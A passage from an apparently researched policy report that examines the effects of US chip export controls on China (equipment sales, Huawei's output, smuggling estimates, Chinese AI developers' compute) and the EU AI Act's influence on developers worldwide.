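| Applied Materials | 37% | 30% | about $10.1 billion | $8.5 billion |
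| Lam Research | 42% | 34% | about $6.3 billion | $6.2 billion |
| KLA | 43% | 33% | about $4.2 billion | $4.0 billion |

China's share fell at all three companies, but at Lam and KLA this was almost entirely because other customers bought more. Applied lost more in China, and its finance chief said that by fiscal 2025 American restrictions had shut it out of more than 20% of the Chinese market. Applied Materials (2026) still reported record revenue of $9.12 billion for the quarter ending in July 2026.

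ASML also expects its Chinese sales to fall in 2026, which it describes as a return to normal, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Some of the fall probably reflects earlier stockpiling. There is less evidence on Japanese companies. Index.vn reports that China imported more than $42 billion of chip-making equipment from Japan between 2020 and 2025, and about $35 billion from the Netherlands, but six-year totals can't show what the 2023 controls changed.

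Chinese makers of semiconductor equipment have grown quickly from a low base. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) puts their share of world sales at 1.2% in 2021 and 6.5% in 2025. Its figure for the total world market is less than half of most industry estimates, so the growth in share is more useful than the exact percentages.

TrendForce's *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026) finds that Chinese lithography poses no near-term threat to ASML, but that Chinese companies are taking revenue from Western and Japanese rivals in other tools for making older kinds of chips. If that continues, Japan's control points will weaken sooner than the Dutch one.

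### Chinese chip output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. In computing power, the 2026 output equals about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, while Nvidia's own output equals about 23 million. Other estimates are lower, including one cited by the Hudson Institute that puts Huawei at 1–2% of American production.

Huawei might have trailed Nvidia even without the controls, but its main shortages are of things the controls cover. Its leading chip of 2025 used processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million chips, and half of the 1.5 million use a slower kind of memory.

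Processors are becoming less of a constraint, but making more of them won't help much until memory supply catches up. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) sets out the method behind its middle estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Epoch got about 530,000 by counting chips that went missing from legal supply chains, and about 700,000 by using the number of sellers in China's grey market and how much each sells.

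Public allegations account for about 282,000 of these chips, and two cases make up almost 90% of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. If the Megaspeed chips were found in a legal location, the total would fall by about 40%.

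The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of it. If 200,000 chips were known to have been smuggled into China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. A ChinaTalk analyst built on work from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch borrowed part of the same method. The CNAS work relied on patchy data. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s.

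Customs records are a better cross-check because they don't depend on smugglers being caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

*5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips by mobile network, describes the arrest in October 2026 of a Californian server seller accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Investigators pieced such cases together from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards, so prosecutions come late and counts of cases for recent years are probably too low.

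Smuggling weakens the export controls but does not cancel their effect. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese buyer gets half to two-thirds as many chips for the same money.

### Chinese developers' access to computing power

Chinese companies could also buy weaker chips legally. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* reported in 2025 that China's share of Nvidia's revenue had fallen from about 22% before the controls to 13%. But Nvidia's total revenue had grown so much that its Chinese revenue had nearly tripled, from about $6 billion a year to about $17 billion. Much of that came from chips Nvidia had designed to stay under the American limits.

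*How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two ChinaTalk analysts' estimates of the computing power available to China, including smuggled chips and foreign data centres. One analyst counted chips and the other estimated how much computing power Chinese AI services would need. Their totals were close, at 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though the second method involves a lot of guesswork.

The American rule of November 2026 targets rented computing power. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This forecast came from unnamed sources one week after the rule took effect, and the complete loss it assumes had not happened.

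The same article shows how hard it will be to isolate the rule's effect. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had already missed its November target for a model with about 3 trillion parameters. In the meantime, it released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. One source said the delay was partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on the answers of a more capable one. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, American companies may be responsible as well as the government.

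### Slowing a rival or paying for its replacement

Supporters say the export controls hold China back at the steps it finds hardest to replace. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls. Critics say the controls guarantee customers to Chinese suppliers that would otherwise have lost them to better foreign products. In their view, the United States is helping to build the industry that will end its power over China.

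CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls limit China's access for now but speed up its search for substitutes. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also from CSIS, argues that some of the recent growth would have happened anyway, because China already had an official policy of replacing foreign chip-making tools before the American controls of 2018.

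The best evidence for the critics comes from a 2007 United States rule that restricted 59 types of product with military uses. The government had considered restricting 18 others but left them out. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the ones left out. Imports of the restricted products from all countries fell by 55%. The affected companies raised research spending by 49% and patent applications by 41%, and their Chinese suppliers' patents on the restricted technologies more than quadrupled.

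That study shows that controls can cause innovation, but not that the innovation produced equivalent goods. Officials left products off the 2007 list partly because they were available elsewhere, so the listed and unlisted products were not perfectly alike. An EUV machine is probably much harder to replace than most of the listed goods.

| Prediction | Made by | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
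| China's AI chip output stays far below America's | Supporters | Correct so far |
| Chinese toolmakers gain market share | Critics | Correct |
| Lost Chinese sales reduce American companies' revenue and research | Critics | Affected suppliers lost revenue; no clear fall in research |
| China returns to American chips if allowed, which weakens Huawei | Critics | No sign of it by April 2026 |
| Huawei still trails Nvidia by years in 2030 | Supporters | Too early to check |

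ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) used an economic model to predict that losing the Chinese market would lower American chipmakers' revenue and then their research spending. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no such harm from recent controls in its sample, which had thirty firms according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The AI boom may have hidden any harm, however.

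The United States' decision in January 2026 to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China is the closest thing to an experiment with looser rules. The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank that favours strict controls, then estimated that China could buy up to a million H200s, with about four times the computing power of the chips it could make itself that year. The newsletter AI Central reported that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China by April because the Chinese government was steering buyers towards domestic chips.

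This counts against the idea that selling more American chips would keep China dependent on them. It also shows a limit to American power, since a licence to sell achieves little if the buyer's government discourages buying. Critics of the earlier controls can fairly argue that those controls may already have made Chinese officials more determined to avoid American chips.

The first two predictions in the table are compatible, because China can build a replacement industry and still be years behind in the most advanced chips. Epoch expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030. If that is right, the United States and its partners will keep most of their leverage over AI chips this decade but lose some of their leverage over older chips.

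### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, and developed the idea in a 2020 book. A company that must follow a strict EU rule to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to follow that rule everywhere than to run two versions of its business. Other governments may then adopt similar laws, sometimes because companies that already comply want their local competitors to face the same costs.

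People often use the term "Brussels effect" more loosely than Bradford does. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that some apply it to the AI Act's reach over foreign providers. But every large market regulates foreign companies that sell there. Bradford's effect begins when, for example, an American developer gives users in Brazil protections that only EU law requires.

Bradford sets five conditions, and frontier AI meets most of them:

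| Condition | Does frontier AI in the EU meet it? |
|---|---|
| A large market | Yes, about 450 million people |
| Officials able to enforce the rule | Partly; the Commission's powers date only from August 2026 |
| Strict rules | Yes, stricter than California's on most points |
| Customers who can't move to escape the rule | Yes; a developer that wants European users has to comply |
| A product that is costly to divide by region | Only in part |

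The last condition is the doubtful one. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world, so a safeguard built in during training tends to reach everyone. But reports to regulators, copyright policies and feature launches are much easier to vary by region.

### How developers have responded to the EU's rules

Most leading American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the closest to what California requires anyway. The transparency and copyright parts, which xAI rejected, are more distinctively European. Signing also has a legal benefit, since the Commission can take it into account when assessing compliance, which may affect fines, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). The signatures therefore show that the EU market matters to developers, but they are weak evidence of how developers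 behave elsewhere.

Signing the Code does not seem to make developers much more open. *MÖVE* (2026), which tests language models for use in the German public sector, scored 39 models on transparency. The 18 from signatories averaged 27.6 and the rest averaged 26.3. Signatories disclosed more about how to use their models but less about training data and computing power, possibly because non-signatories release more open models. Much of the information disclosed under the Code also goes to the AI Office, so a public test can't measure it.

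*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched Hugging Face, a platform where developers worldwide share models, and found that explicit references to the EU AI Act are still rare. Developers who mention the Act mostly state who is responsible for compliance, often the user, and seldom explain how to comply. This suggests that the Act does not have a strong Brussels effect on smaller developers, although they may follow it without mentioning it.

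Some companies have kept products out of Europe instead. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features in the EU, citing competition law, and introduced them there the following spring. Meta withheld its Llama models that can read images, citing unpredictable regulation, and their licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. These decisions show that companies can offer different AI products in different regions, but they are not evidence about the AI Act, because its duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply.

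A developer could probably write one safety framework for both California and the EU, sending the full text to the AI Office and publishing a redacted version. Anthropic instead wrote a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025, alongside its existing policy. A better test of the EU's influence is whether developers' worldwide frameworks now include anything that only the EU asks for, such as coverage of large-scale manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out, though it had studied the subject for years. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework that April, when drafts of the Code already covered manipulation, but it still signed the Code.
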